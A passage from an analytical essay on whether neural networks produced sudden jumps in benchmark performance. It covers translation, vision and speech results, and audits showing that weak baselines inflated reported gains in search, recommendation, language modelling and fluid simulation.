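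At WMT in 2016, researchers from the competing groups ranked anonymous translations side by side. The organisers' slides, *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016), show that Edinburgh's neural system won outright in four of its eight translation directions, tied for first in three and tied for second in one. All four systems in the top group for Finnish to English were statistical, but Edinburgh had not entered a neural system in that direction.

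The organisers also tried having online workers score fluency (is this good English?) and adequacy (does it keep the meaning?) separately, from 0 to 100. Sennrich compares Edinburgh's neural system with an anonymous online service on translation into English from four languages. On average, the neural system scored 13% higher for fluency but only 1% higher for adequacy. Its adequacy was slightly better from Czech and German, and slightly worse from Romanian and Russian. The comparison was demanding because online services could use any training data. Still, it suggests that the judges preferred neural translation more for its fluency than its accuracy.

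One of Sennrich's examples is a German sentence that means "A year later, Fed officials reversed those cuts." The phrase-based system gave it the opposite meaning, writing that the Fed representatives "made these cuts". The neural system got the verb right but attributed the reversal to "FedEx officials". Accuracy improved more gradually than fluency. On a test of ambiguous German nouns, a single Edinburgh network preferred the right translation 83.5% of the time in 2016 and 86.7% in 2017, while people score about 96%.

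Neural translation was usually better in other comparisons from the time too, but the margin varied. In 2016, Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues trained neural and phrase-based systems on United Nations documents in 30 translation directions. The neural systems had equal or higher BLEU scores in nearly all of them, with the largest gains where one language was Chinese.

In the same year, Google announced that its neural system made 60% fewer errors, on average, than its existing phrase-based system. The figure came from raters who scored translations of isolated, simple sentences from 0 to 6. It is the share of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators that the neural system closed, rather than a reduction in counted errors. For English to French, the average score rose from 4.9 to 5.3, and human translations got 5.5. The improvement is real, but simple sentences left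 only a small gap to close, so even a small gain in score was a large percentage of it.

Sheila Castilho and colleagues checked such claims in 2017 with three studies of their own, covering product listings, patents and online courses. Neural output was more fluent, but the results for accuracy and correction effort were inconsistent, and they warned against overselling the method. Koehn and Knowles note that Google, the translation company Systran and the UN's patent agency had already moved quickly to adopt it.

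### Where BLEU misleads

BLEU scores and human judgments can differ widely. In 2016, human judges ranked a rule-based system from the company PROMT first for English to Russian, although its BLEU score of 22.3 was lower than those of eight other systems, including Edinburgh's neural system at 26.0. For English to German, the judges placed PROMT's system in a tie for fifth to tenth with a BLEU score of 23.4, and Edinburgh's phrase-based system 13th or 14th with 28.4. BLEU favours statistical systems because they learn their phrases from text similar to the reference translation, and their developers tune the weights to maximise BLEU or a similar measure. A rule-based system can translate a sentence correctly but get little credit because its wording differs from the reference.

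BLEU also understated the quality of syntax-based translation, which affects estimates of the jump's size. On English to German in 2013, Edinburgh's syntax-based system scored 0.7 BLEU points lower than its phrase-based one, but Koehn reports that judges preferred the syntax-based system in 55% of comparisons. It may therefore have been the best statistical system of 2013 despite its lower score.

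In this translation direction, the neural system's lead over the best engineered system looks smaller in the judges' 2016 ratings, listed by Bojar and colleagues, than in the BLEU scores. The ratings come from a method first used to rank video game players, and only the differences between them are meaningful.

| Edinburgh system, 2016 | English to German, BLEU | English to German, judges | German to English, BLEU | German to English, judges |
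|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 34.2 | 0.49 | 38.6 | 0.82 |
| Syntax-based | 30.6 | 0.29 | 34.4 | 0.19 |
| Phrase-based | 28.4 | −0.26 | 35.1 | 0.04 |

For English to German, the neural system scored 5.8 BLEU points higher than the phrase-based one, and 62% of that gap was between the neural and syntax-based systems. In the judges' ratings that share was only 27%, so most of the improvement over phrase-based translation had already come from grammar rules with some neural components. Edinburgh's syntax-based system also finished ahead of a neural entry from New York and Montréal. For German to English, the judges rated syntax-based translation only slightly better than phrase-based, and the neural system far better than both. Montréal's neural system had come only sixth or seventh in that direction a year earlier, so the evidence for a jump in 2016 is stronger for German to English than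 for English to German, the direction that Edinburgh's chart made famous.

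## Were neural networks already winning on smaller tests?

Neural networks had competed on smaller tests of handwriting, road signs and speech since the 1990s, and from about 2009 they won many of them, though they also lost some. These results, like the trends on ImageNet, Switchboard and WMT, were evidence about where each field was heading. Someone who followed both the wins and the losses could have expected networks to do well on the large tests, but in vision the best evidence appeared only months before AlexNet.

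### Handwritten digits

MNIST is a test of recognising handwritten digits, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. Half of the digits come from employees of the US Census Bureau and half from high-school students, whose writing is harder to recognise. The main rival of neural networks was the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. *THE MNIST DATABASE* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) lists results for dozens of methods. The table gives the lowest error listed up to each year.

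| Year | Neural networks | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.70% | 0.80% (SVM) |
| 2002 | 0.70% | 0.56% (SVM) |
| 2003 | 0.40% | 0.56% (SVM) |
| 2007 | 0.39% | 0.52% (nearest neighbour) |
| 2010 | 0.35% | 0.52% (nearest neighbour) |
| 2012 | 0.23% | 0.52% (nearest neighbour) |

The record changed hands twice. In 1998 a combination of LeCun's convolutional networks was slightly ahead, but in 2002 DeCoste and Schölkopf reported the lowest error so far with an SVM, in *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines*. By then networks were unfashionable. In 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with SVMs in the title were more likely to be. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt describe this in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document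 Analysis*, the 2003 Microsoft paper in which they won the record back for networks.

The convolutional network's margin over the SVM came mostly from its training data. When trained with shifted, rotated and skewed copies of the digits, the network had an error of 0.6%, the same as the SVM after rounding. Its error fell to 0.4% with elastic distortions, which give every pixel a small random displacement and then smooth the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together. The distorted digits look as if they were written with an unsteady hand. It is unclear whether the SVM would have gained as much from elastic distortions. A hybrid from 2007, which passed a network's features to an SVM, did no better with them (0.56%) than with the simpler kind (0.54%).

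The next advance came from hardware. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used a plain, fully connected network without convolution and a training method that was decades old. A graphics card ran the training about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, so the group could train networks with up to 12 million weights on an endless supply of distorted digits. The smallest network had an error rate of 0.49% and the largest 0.35%. The group called the latter significantly better than the old record of 0.39%, but the difference is four digits out of 10,000, and chance alone could easily move a count of 35 errors by six either way.

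On this list, the lowest error fell by about 11% a year from 1998 to 2003, 2% a year from 2003 to 2010, and 19% a year from 2010 to 2012. The faster pace after 2010 fits a change of slope that began with the use of graphics cards. However, the improvement from 2010 to 2012 was only 12 fewer misread digits, and people get about 0.2% wrong, so there was almost no room left on MNIST to measure how much networks were improving.

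### Road signs, Chinese characters and small photographs

A 2011 contest, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, gave a clearer result. Programs had to identify 43 kinds of road sign in images from video the organisers had filmed from a car. *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)* (German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, 2011) gives the scores from the first stage, held online in January. IDSIA, the Swiss laboratory where Cireşan and Schmidhuber worked, had the lowest error rate, 1.02%. Sermanet and LeCun had 1.03% with a convolutional network. The best engineered entry, an SVM that used counts of edge directions, had 2.12%. IDSIA's entry was also partly engineered, because it combined a convolutional network with a second network that used similar edge counts.

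Some neural networks did worse than the organisers' baseline, a simple linear classifier on edge counts with an error rate of 3.68%. One team's three convolutional networks had error rates of 5.6% to 9.8%, and another entrant's networks got more than half of the signs wrong.

*Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, reports the results of the final, held later that year on new pictures. IDSIA's ensemble of convolutional networks had an error rate of 0.54%, compared with 0.78% for the best human, 1.69% for Sermanet and LeCun, and 3.86% for the best engineered system. The engineered system's error rate was about seven times IDSIA's, but the strongest engineered team from the first stage is missing from the final's top three, so the gap may partly reflect who took part. The test was also less precise than its 12,630 pictures suggest, because each individual sign appears in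 30 of them. One overexposed sign caused more than 15% of the winner's errors.

*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, February 2012) reported results with similar committees on several other tests. One was a set of Chinese characters, both as scanned images and as recorded pen movements. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of ten kinds of object, each 32 pixels square, and NORB has photographs of toys on cluttered backgrounds. The next table combines these results with the first stage of the road sign contest, and compares the networks with the best method of another kind.

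| Test | Training images | Best other method | Networks | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.52% | 0.23% | 56% |
| Road signs, first stage | about 26,000 | 2.12% | 1.02% | 52% |
| Chinese characters, scanned | 939,000 | 10.01% | 6.5% | 35% |
| Chinese characters, pen movements | 940,000 | 7.61% | 5.61% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 18.50% | 11.21% | 39% |
| NORB | 58,000 | 5.00% | 3.57% | 29% |

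For NORB, the table gives the committee's score with the smaller training set used by earlier researchers. Cireşan and colleagues also report 2.70% after training on five times as many pictures, and they base their headline improvement of 46% on that figure.

The Chinese results also need some caution. The rival scores come from a 2010 contest in which four groups entered nine systems (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2010, *Chinese handwriting recognition contest 2010*). The 2011 contest had a larger and better field, and its best pen-movement entry had an error of 4.23% (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2011, *ICDAR 2011 Chinese handwriting recognition competition*). That contest used unpublished test data, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the committee's 5.61% may not have been the best available.

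Until that February, neural networks were behind on the two tests with photographs of objects, CIFAR-10 and NORB. Adam Coates and Andrew Ng held the previous records on both. They used sparse coding, which describes each small patch of a picture as a mixture of a few stored patterns. Their system learned these patterns from data, but it had no deep stack of learned layers. In 2011 its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 18.5%, against 19.5% for IDSIA's convolutional network. On NORB it was 5.0%, against 5.6% for another group's convolutional network.

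IDSIA's lead on CIFAR-10 also depended on supporting techniques. Without altered copies of the training pictures, a single network had an error of about 28%, far worse than sparse coding. Shifting the pictures slightly cut the error to 20%, and small rotations and changes of scale cut it by about three more points. The remaining improvement came from averaging eight networks.

Neural networks had hardly any results on larger photographs. Engineered methods won the first two ImageNet contests, and the PASCAL VOC scores that Chatfield and colleagues collected include no network before late 2013.

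### Speech and cursive writing

Neural speech recognition was also about twenty years old by the time of the Switchboard result. In the early 1990s researchers built the same kind of hybrid as Microsoft's 2011 system, but their networks had only one or two hidden layers and did not predict context-dependent states. Hinton and colleagues write that the gains from a single hidden layer were too small to seriously challenge GMMs, and that neither the computers nor the training methods of the time could handle many layers and large amounts of speech. Researchers continued to use networks mainly as a source of extra features for GMM systems.

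*New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) describes more specific reasons why other designs stalled. Recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next, were too hard to train. Researchers also tried convolutional networks, but they slid the filters along the time axis, which probably added little because the HMM already handled variations in timing. Sliding the filters across frequencies, which helps with differences between voices, worked well two decades later.

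The revival began on TIMIT, a small test in which a system has to identify phones, the individual sounds of speech. Researchers from Toronto presented a deep network for it at a workshop in 2009. Deng and colleagues recall that the network was "only slightly superior" to the best existing system, a model of how the vocal tract moves. Microsoft's researchers stayed interested because the two systems made very different mistakes, which suggested that the network had learned something new.

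Hinton and colleagues list later results on TIMIT's 192 core test sentences. The phone error rate works like WER, with sounds instead of words.

| System | Phone error rate |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network, earlier work | 26.1% |
| Vocal tract model | 24.8% |
| Deep network, random starting weights | 23.4% |
| Deep network, pretrained | 22.4% |
| Deep network, pretrained, trained on whole sequences | 22.1% |
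| GMM-HMM, well trained | 21.7% |
| Deep network, pretrained, simpler input | 20.7% |
| Best deep network, simpler input | 20.5% |

With the standard hand-designed coefficients as input, the deep networks made more errors than the GMM. They did better only when researchers skipped a step of the hand-designed processing and gave them the energy in each frequency band, which GMMs handle poorly because neighbouring bands rise and fall together. Even then, the best network made only 6% fewer errors than the GMM. The GMM result appeared at about the same time as the early network results and improved on earlier work by a similar amount, so in 2009 or 2010 TIMIT results gave little reason to favour either method. However, the comparison put the networks at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the GMM used information about neighbouring sounds and they did not.

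The first large success came in 2010 on Bing voice search, where recordings were full of noise, music, accents and hesitations. After training on 24 hours of speech, a deep network got 69.6% of sentences completely right, compared with 63.8% for a strong GMM, so it made errors in 16% fewer sentences. With 48 hours of labelled speech, the network reached 71.7%. Its design came from the TIMIT work, and Microsoft then applied the Bing training recipe unchanged to Switchboard.

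Reading cursive handwriting resembles recognizing speech, because a system has to read a sequence without knowing where one letter ends and the next begins. The usual systems here also combined HMMs with hand-designed features. Graves, in *Offline Arabic Handwriting Recognition*, describes a recurrent network that learned directly from raw images and won several prizes at a 2009 conference on document analysis, including first place in reading handwritten Arabic. *Arabic Handwriting Recognition Competition* (Märgner, 2009) reports that seven groups entered 17 systems in that contest, which used the names of Tunisian towns. The network needed no features specific to Arabic, which was a better sign than the prize that it would work on other tasks. But reading names from a list of towns is a much smaller problem than reading free text.

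### Could anyone have predicted the later results?

In vision, a forecast based on the small tests would have been close to AlexNet's actual ImageNet result. The median reduction in error in the table of vision tests is 37%. Applying it to the best ImageNet error of 2011, 25.8%, gives 16.2%, and AlexNet's comparable entry scored 16.4%. Even the smallest reduction in the table gives 19%, well below the 23.6% expected from the old trend.

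This forecast is easier to make now than it was then. Five of the six rows come from a paper in which a laboratory reported its own successes, and the calculation assumes that the same margin would hold for much larger and more varied pictures. The close match is partly luck, since the six reductions give results ranging from 11% to 19%. The forecast also depends heavily on its date. In the middle of 2011, the same observer would have seen networks winning on digits and road signs but losing on CIFAR-10 and NORB, the tests most like ImageNet, and might reasonably have predicted no gain.

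The Chinese character test was the best evidence that networks could handle a large task. It had nearly as many training images as ImageNet and almost four times as many categories. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that training, which took days with a graphics card, would have taken more than a year without one. By early 2012, size was no longer an obstacle, but a character centered in a blank square is much easier to find than an object in a photograph.

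In speech recognition, neural networks were already winning on small tests, but by less than they later won on larger ones. They reduced errors by 6% on TIMIT, 16% on Bing voice search and 32% on Switchboard, where the comparison was with GMMs that did not adapt to the speaker. The three figures count errors in sounds, sentences and words respectively, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, the gain grew with the size of the task, and even the Microsoft team, which knew the earlier results well, expected at most 20% on Switchboard. In translation, neural results at IWSLT and WMT in 2015 signalled the change about a year ahead.

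Sceptics in 2010 had reason to doubt results on small tests, which had misled people before. Networks held the MNIST record from 2003 onwards but did not start to take over computer vision until 2012. The speech hybrids of the 1990s had looked promising too. Hinton and colleagues warned that gains on TIMIT do not always carry over to large vocabularies and less controlled recordings.

But the earlier failures had known causes, some of which were disappearing. Cireşan and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that computing power per euro had been growing by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, and argued that this might matter more than better algorithms. They wrote that their approach "obviously holds great promise" for other recognition problems. The growth in computing power was probably the most useful clue for a forecaster, because it explained why networks might succeed where they had failed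 before, which test scores alone did not show.

Other researchers wrote more cautiously. In 2003 Simard and colleagues believed that convolutional networks would do best on visual tasks in general, but the applications they named all involved reading documents or handwriting. Stallkamp and colleagues noted in 2012 that convolutional networks learn their own features, while most vision systems used hand-made ones. They also stressed how much computing the networks needed, and found it "striking" that a linear classifier that needed little computing did so well. Even insiders had little theory to guide them. Deng and colleagues admit that the first successful recipe for speech rested on many intuitive guesses, and that training was too slow to find out which ones mattered. By the autumn of 2012, networks had a clear lead on digits, and Deng (2012) wrote in *The MNIST Database of Handwritten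 Digit Images for Machine Learning Research* that they tended to do significantly better than other classifiers.

### The dispute over credit

In his critique of the *Nature* review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, Schmidhuber cites the road sign contest as proof that convolutional networks had triumphed before AlexNet. The contest supports that, but his comparison, a third of the errors of the nearest rival program, shows only IDSIA's lead over another neural group. Both programs were convolutional networks, and LeCun was on the second-place team. The first-stage figures are better evidence that networks led engineered methods, since a network made about half as many errors as the strongest engineered entry.

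IDSIA's networks of 2011 and 2012 already had much of what made AlexNet work. Both teams used several convolutional layers, trained on graphics cards with altered copies of the pictures, and averaged the predictions of several networks. AlexNet added dropout and a simpler formula for each unit's output, and used pictures with more than 20 times as many pixels as IDSIA's largest. The overlap doesn't show that either team borrowed from the other, because many of the ideas were older than both. Cireşan and colleagues trace convolutional networks to Kunihiko Fukushima's work of 1980 and LeCun's improvements to it, and in their 2010 paper they list neural networks that ran on graphics cards as early as 2005.

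## How much of an apparent leap comes from weak baselines?

On Switchboard, Microsoft's network made 32% fewer errors than one GMM system and only 1% fewer than another. Since 2009, researchers in several other fields have rechecked published comparisons against stronger baselines. The new method's lead usually shrank, and in some fields it disappeared.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

A reported gain has up to three parts: the new method's own advantage, the tuning that the baseline lacked, and any difference in data or computing power. For error rates,

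reported gain = (E_weak − E_tuned) + (E_tuned − E_matched) + (E_matched − E_new)

E_weak is the baseline's reported error, E_tuned is its error after proper tuning, and E_matched is its error when it also has the same data and computing power as the new system. E_new is the new system's error. Only the difference E_matched − E_new measures the method's own advantage.

Hinton and colleagues describe an experiment on broadcast news with enough results to fill in every term. The researchers trained a deep network to recognise fragments of speech sounds, compressed its output to 40 numbers, and gave those numbers to a GMM in place of the usual hand-designed features. Both systems had the same number of states and bell curves. The table shows the word error rate as the researchers added each stage of IBM's standard recipe.

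| Stage of the recipe | GMM, 50 hours | Neural features, 50 hours | GMM, 430 hours | Neural features, 430 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features adapted to the speaker | 24.8% | 20.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Discriminative training of the features | 20.7% | 19.0% | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| Discriminative training of the model | 19.6% | 18.1% | 16.5% | 15.8% |
| Further adaptation to the speaker | 18.8% | 17.5% | 16.0% | 15.5% |

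The neural features reduced errors by 17% with 50 hours of speech and the simplest recipe. The reduction was 7% with the full recipe, and 3% with the full recipe and 430 hours of speech. A paper could have accurately reported any of these three figures.

The best neural system in the table is 9.3 points better than the worst GMM. Tuning accounts for 6.0 points of that gain, data for 2.8 and the neural features for 0.5 when they are added last. If the neural features are added first, they account for 4.2 points, tuning for 3.1 and data for 2.0. The split depends on the order because the three improvements partly correct the same mistakes, and those corrections are counted under whichever improvement is added first. The 0.5 is the better figure for judging whether a record broke its trend, because it measures what the network adds to the best available system. The 4.2 is closer to what a laboratory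 without IBM's recipe would have gained from the neural features.

Hinton and colleagues' results on other speech tasks fit the same pattern. On broadcast news and YouTube videos, where the GMM baselines adapted to the speaker, deep networks reduced errors by 7% and 9%. On Google's voice input and Switchboard, where the baselines did not adapt, the reductions were 23% and 32%. The tasks differ in other ways, so adaptation may explain only part of the difference in error reductions.

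### Document search

The best-known audit, *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009), predates the switch to deep learning. It collected the scores that papers at two leading conferences had reported since 1998 on shared tests of document search. Dozens of experiments had beaten their own baselines, but the survey found "no evidence that ad-hoc retrieval technology has improved" in a decade or more (quoted in Lin, 2018). Each paper had compared a new idea with a system that lacked it, and the gains did not accumulate when measured against the best earlier systems.

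Ten years later, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, repeated the exercise for a single test, from a 2004 contest with 249 search topics. They found 109 papers with comparable scores, 18 of which used neural methods. The scores are average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median entry in the contest had scored 0.258 and the best 0.333.

| | All 109 papers | 18 neural papers |
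|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the median 2004 entry | 36 | 8 |
| Best result below the median 2004 entry | 25 | 4 |
| Best result below untuned query expansion | 65 | 12 |
| Best result above the best 2004 entry | 6 | 0 |

Query expansion is a standard technique that takes words from the top search results, adds them to the query and searches again. Most of the papers reported lower scores than it gets with its default settings. The highest score, 0.369, dated from 2009.

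Yang and colleagues then tested whether neural models would still improve on a strong baseline. They tuned query expansion until it scored 0.303, and used five neural models to reorder its results. Only one produced a statistically significant gain, raising the score to 0.315. That model's inventors had reported an improvement from 0.255 to 0.279 over a plainer baseline, so about half of the original gain remained. The models had few labelled queries to learn from, and Yang and colleagues accept that neural networks may do much better with large companies' search logs.

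### Old methods, run again

Around 2014, neural word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) appeared clearly better than older ones built from counts of neighbouring words. In *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) traced much of the gain to design choices and settings introduced with the neural algorithms. When they applied the same choices to count-based vectors, these vectors improved by similar amounts, and neither approach kept an overall lead.

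A weak baseline can also exaggerate the gap between two neural networks. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, with two designs from 2016 that had beaten it at predicting the next word of a text. They used an automatic tuner to choose the settings for all three models and measured the results in perplexity. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

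| Design, with 24 to 28 million weights | Published perplexity | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Tuning improved the LSTM, the oldest design, by 10.7 points and the newer designs by only 3.2 and 4.3, which was enough to put the LSTM first. Melis and colleagues think the highway network gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which is hard to avoid while developing a method. They also found that an LSTM did worse on a second collection of text when it used settings chosen for the first, with a perplexity of 76.3 compared with 65.9 when tuned for the new text.

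Recommendation systems, which predict what a person will like, have had the harshest audits. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 neural methods from four leading conference series and reproduced seven. They compared these with simple methods, such as recommending what people with similar tastes had chosen, and made 35 attempts to find good settings for each simple method. The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural methods. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear one. In one case, the best method was to recommend the most popular items to everyone. It placed the right item in its top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio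 and colleagues, 2019), found the same problem with 11 of 12 reproducible methods.

Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, retested a standard baseline on a set of ten million film ratings that researchers had used for years. The baseline, Bayesian matrix factorization, gives each viewer and each film a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Its published error was 0.8197, and five years of new methods, some of them neural, had brought the record down to 0.7634. When Rendle and colleagues set up the old baseline carefully, its error was 0.7633. Adding refinements about ten years old, such as accounting for when people gave their ratings, lowered this to 0.7485. This beat the record by 0.015, nearly as much as the 0.018 that new methods had gained between 2013 and 2017.

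In metric learning, newer methods seem to help a little when old and new are rerun under the same conditions, but far less than their papers claimed. These methods train a network to place similar pictures close together, and they differ mainly in the loss function, the formula that measures how wrong the network is during training. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested 14 loss functions from 2006 to 2019 with the same network, the same altered copies of the pictures and 50 rounds of tuning each. Many papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of the oldest, the contrastive loss. In the rerun, it came first on one of three sets of pictures, with 68.1%, and was three to four points behind the best on the other two.

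Much of the rest came from better networks. One widely cited paper used a newer network than competing papers did. Before any metric learning, that network scored 48.7% on the first set of pictures, while the older one scored 41.1%.

### Fluid simulation

Engineers simulate air and water by solving partial differential equations, and many papers report that a neural network does this faster than standard numerical methods. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 articles that made this claim. They checked whether each article compared speed at equal accuracy, or accuracy at equal speed, and whether it used an efficient numerical method for the equation in question. Accuracy matters because a numerical solver can always run faster on a coarser grid, so comparing a rough neural answer with a very precise numerical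 one proves little.

Sixty of the 76 articles broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 were fair. The fair ones tended to report smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim also reran ten results, mostly from highly cited articles, with better baselines. The numerical method did better in seven of them. One network, which its inventors had described as up to a thousand times faster, turned out to be seven times faster, which is still a useful gain. Another, reported as 12 times faster, turned out to be at least 35 times slower.

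These ten were not a random sample, and the judgments about the other articles rest partly on the two researchers' expertise. But the researchers gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure, so the count of 60 is more likely to be too low than too high. The search ended in April 2023 and left out weather and climate, so the figures do not cover more recent work or those two fields.

### When the new method is the undertuned one

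A comparison can also understate a new method if that method is the one that lacks tuning. Koehn and Knowles trained neural and phrase-based systems to translate from English to Spanish, repeatedly doubling the amount of training text from 0.4 million words to 386 million. With the least text, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU points and the phrase-based one 16.4. The neural system pulled ahead at about 15 million words, and with all the text it led by 31.1 to 28.4. A phrase-based system with an extra language model, built from two billion words of Spanish, reached 30.4, so the neural system needed much more text to overtake it.

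Koehn and Knowles's conclusion that neural translation needs a great deal of data was soon widely accepted. They had used settings suited to large collections of text even for their smallest ones. In *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich and Zhang (2019) suspected that these settings were to blame for the poor results with little data. They tested this on talks translated from German to English.

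| System | BLEU, 100,000 words | BLEU, 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 | 26.6 |
| Neural, settings similar to Koehn and Knowles's | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| Neural, newer techniques added | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| Neural, also tuned for little data | 16.6 | 32.8 |

The tuned network beat the phrase-based system even with 100,000 words, the smallest amount tested, so the threshold for this pair of languages is at most 100,000 words, or 1/150 of Koehn and Knowles's 15 million. The most useful changes were splitting words into smaller pieces, since a network can't learn much about a piece it has seen only twice, and hiding some of the words at random during training. The same method also worked for Korean to English, where the network scored 10.4 and the phrase-based system 6.6.

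Koehn and Knowles's earlier result was not exactly wrong, because they had measured how much data neural translation needed as people commonly built it in 2017. Newer techniques accounted for 7.2 of the 16.6 points gained with 100,000 words, and for nearly all of the improvement with 3.2 million words. If they made a mistake, it was treating this data requirement as a property of the method. There were already signs that it wasn't. Östling and Tiedemann (2017), in *Neural machine translation for low-resource languages*, also found phrase-based translation better with little data, but their adapted network produced acceptable translations from only 70,000 words and punctuation marks.

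An undertuned new method makes the switch look more sudden. The method seems hopeless until somebody finds the right settings, and then its score leaps. Back-translated text produced such a leap for Edinburgh's translation network.

### Why weak baselines persist

Tuning a baseline properly takes a lot of work. Melis and colleagues' tuner needed about 1,500 training runs to find good settings for one LSTM, and they point out that the same care would take far more computation in translation, where the standard datasets are much larger. A search also helps only if it covers the right settings. Rendle and colleagues mention shuffling the training data, centring the ratings and stopping the training early, which people experienced with a method do without thinking but a newcomer may never try. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that began in 2006, shows how long good tuning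 can take. Several strong groups published results for basic matrix factorization, with errors on one set of ratings ranging from 0.94 to 0.916. That spread is a quarter of the improvement that won the million-dollar prize in 2009.

Researchers also have little reason to tune old methods well. The Netflix contestants had good reason to, because they wanted the lowest error, whether it came from a new method or an old one with better settings. But a journal or conference rarely accepts a paper whose only finding is that an old method works better than people thought. This affects what papers report. One neural recommender that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined was published with its own best settings, but with no information on how its inventors had tuned the baselines.

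Once a low score is published, other papers copy it. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low scores for the contrastive loss and a similar old method to a 2016 paper, which had trained both on a small fraction of the available pairs of pictures and given one of them a setting about ten times too large. Most later papers cited those scores instead of running the old methods again. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues describe a related problem, in which papers compare each new neural method only with earlier neural methods. If the first of these never beat a good simple method, the later ones may not either, and the comparisons would not show it.

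Selective reporting hides the failures. To measure this, McGreivy and Hakim compared their 76 articles with 60 others that used a kind of network its users know is generally much slower than standard solvers. Of the articles with a speed advantage to report, 80% mentioned speed or cost in the abstract, compared with 8% of the others. McGreivy and Hakim describe well-meaning people who look for places where machine learning helps and lose interest in the places where it doesn't.

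### How to spot one

A statistical significance test will not reveal a weak baseline, because it only measures how much the scores vary within one setup. One paper reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for Bayesian matrix factorization on the film ratings. Rendle and colleagues' better setup lowered the published error by 0.056, which is 140 times that standard deviation. Shared code doesn't reveal a weak baseline either, since running it reproduces the same poor setup.

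Old contest results are a better guide than the baselines in a new method's paper, because contest entrants wanted their own method to win and were less likely to undertune it. Anyone could have checked the 109 document search papers against the contest scores from 2004. Contest entries can still be undertuned, and even the Fisher vectors that AlexNet beat had some room for tuning.

Published scores sometimes contradict each other. The table of results for the film ratings listed two baselines with different names and errors of 0.826 and 0.803. Rendle and colleagues recognised them as essentially the same method, so at least one of the scores must have come from a poor setup. They also found it suspicious that the Bayesian version, which had done better than related methods in the Netflix Prize, did worse than them in this table.

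If no such record exists, a reader can check who ran the baseline, how much effort went into it, and whether the comparison included a trivial method. The size of the claimed gain is also a clue. A thousandfold speed-up over a method that specialists have refined for decades is possible, but it is more likely that the two methods were compared at different levels of accuracy.

### A delay or a defeat?

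Defenders of learned methods can reply that a stronger baseline often delays the switch without preventing it. The length of the delay is easy to estimate if the old method has stopped improving and the new one removes a constant share r of its errors each year:

delay in years = log(E_weak / E_strong) / −log(1 − r)

After 2011, the error rate of neural speech recognizers fell by about 16% a year. Speaker adaptation lowered the error rate of Microsoft's GMM from 23.6% to 20.4%, a gain that neural recognizers would make in ten months at that pace. IBM's 2004 system would have had an error rate of roughly 12% on the same calls, which neural recognizers, at the same pace, would reach about a year and a half after Microsoft's 2011 network. A stronger baseline can therefore erase a jump and still make little difference to when the new method becomes more accurate than the old one.

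Document search gives some support to the reply too. While Yang and colleagues were writing their sceptical paper, a new neural model by MacAvaney and colleagues scored 0.538 on the same 2004 test, using a measure based on the first 20 results. The tuned query expansion scored 0.451, and the best of the five reordering models scored 0.472. Yang and colleagues were right about the papers they covered, but their findings would have been a poor basis for predicting that neural models would keep failing.

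However, the reply works best in fields where we already know that the networks won. There was no sign of an approaching crossover for the neural recommenders of 2015 to 2018, or for most of the fluid solvers that McGreivy and Hakim reran. For word vectors, the neural algorithms led largely because of choices that the older methods could also adopt, so there was hardly any advantage left to delay. In 2018, there was little evidence in those fields that every neural method would soon overtake its tuned rivals.

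A weak baseline also inflates the first comparison with a new method, but it doesn't affect how fast that method improves afterwards. After 2012, networks on ImageNet were mainly competing with other networks, and the error kept falling by about a third each year. Better tuning of Fisher vectors would not have changed those later scores. A rising curve can still mislead people about the cause of the progress. Accuracy in metric learning papers rose for years, and researchers credited their new loss functions. According to Musgrave and colleagues, much of the rise came from newer networks, better use of the training images, and choosing settings by their test scores.

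## Did protein structure prediction and weather forecasting change in the same way?

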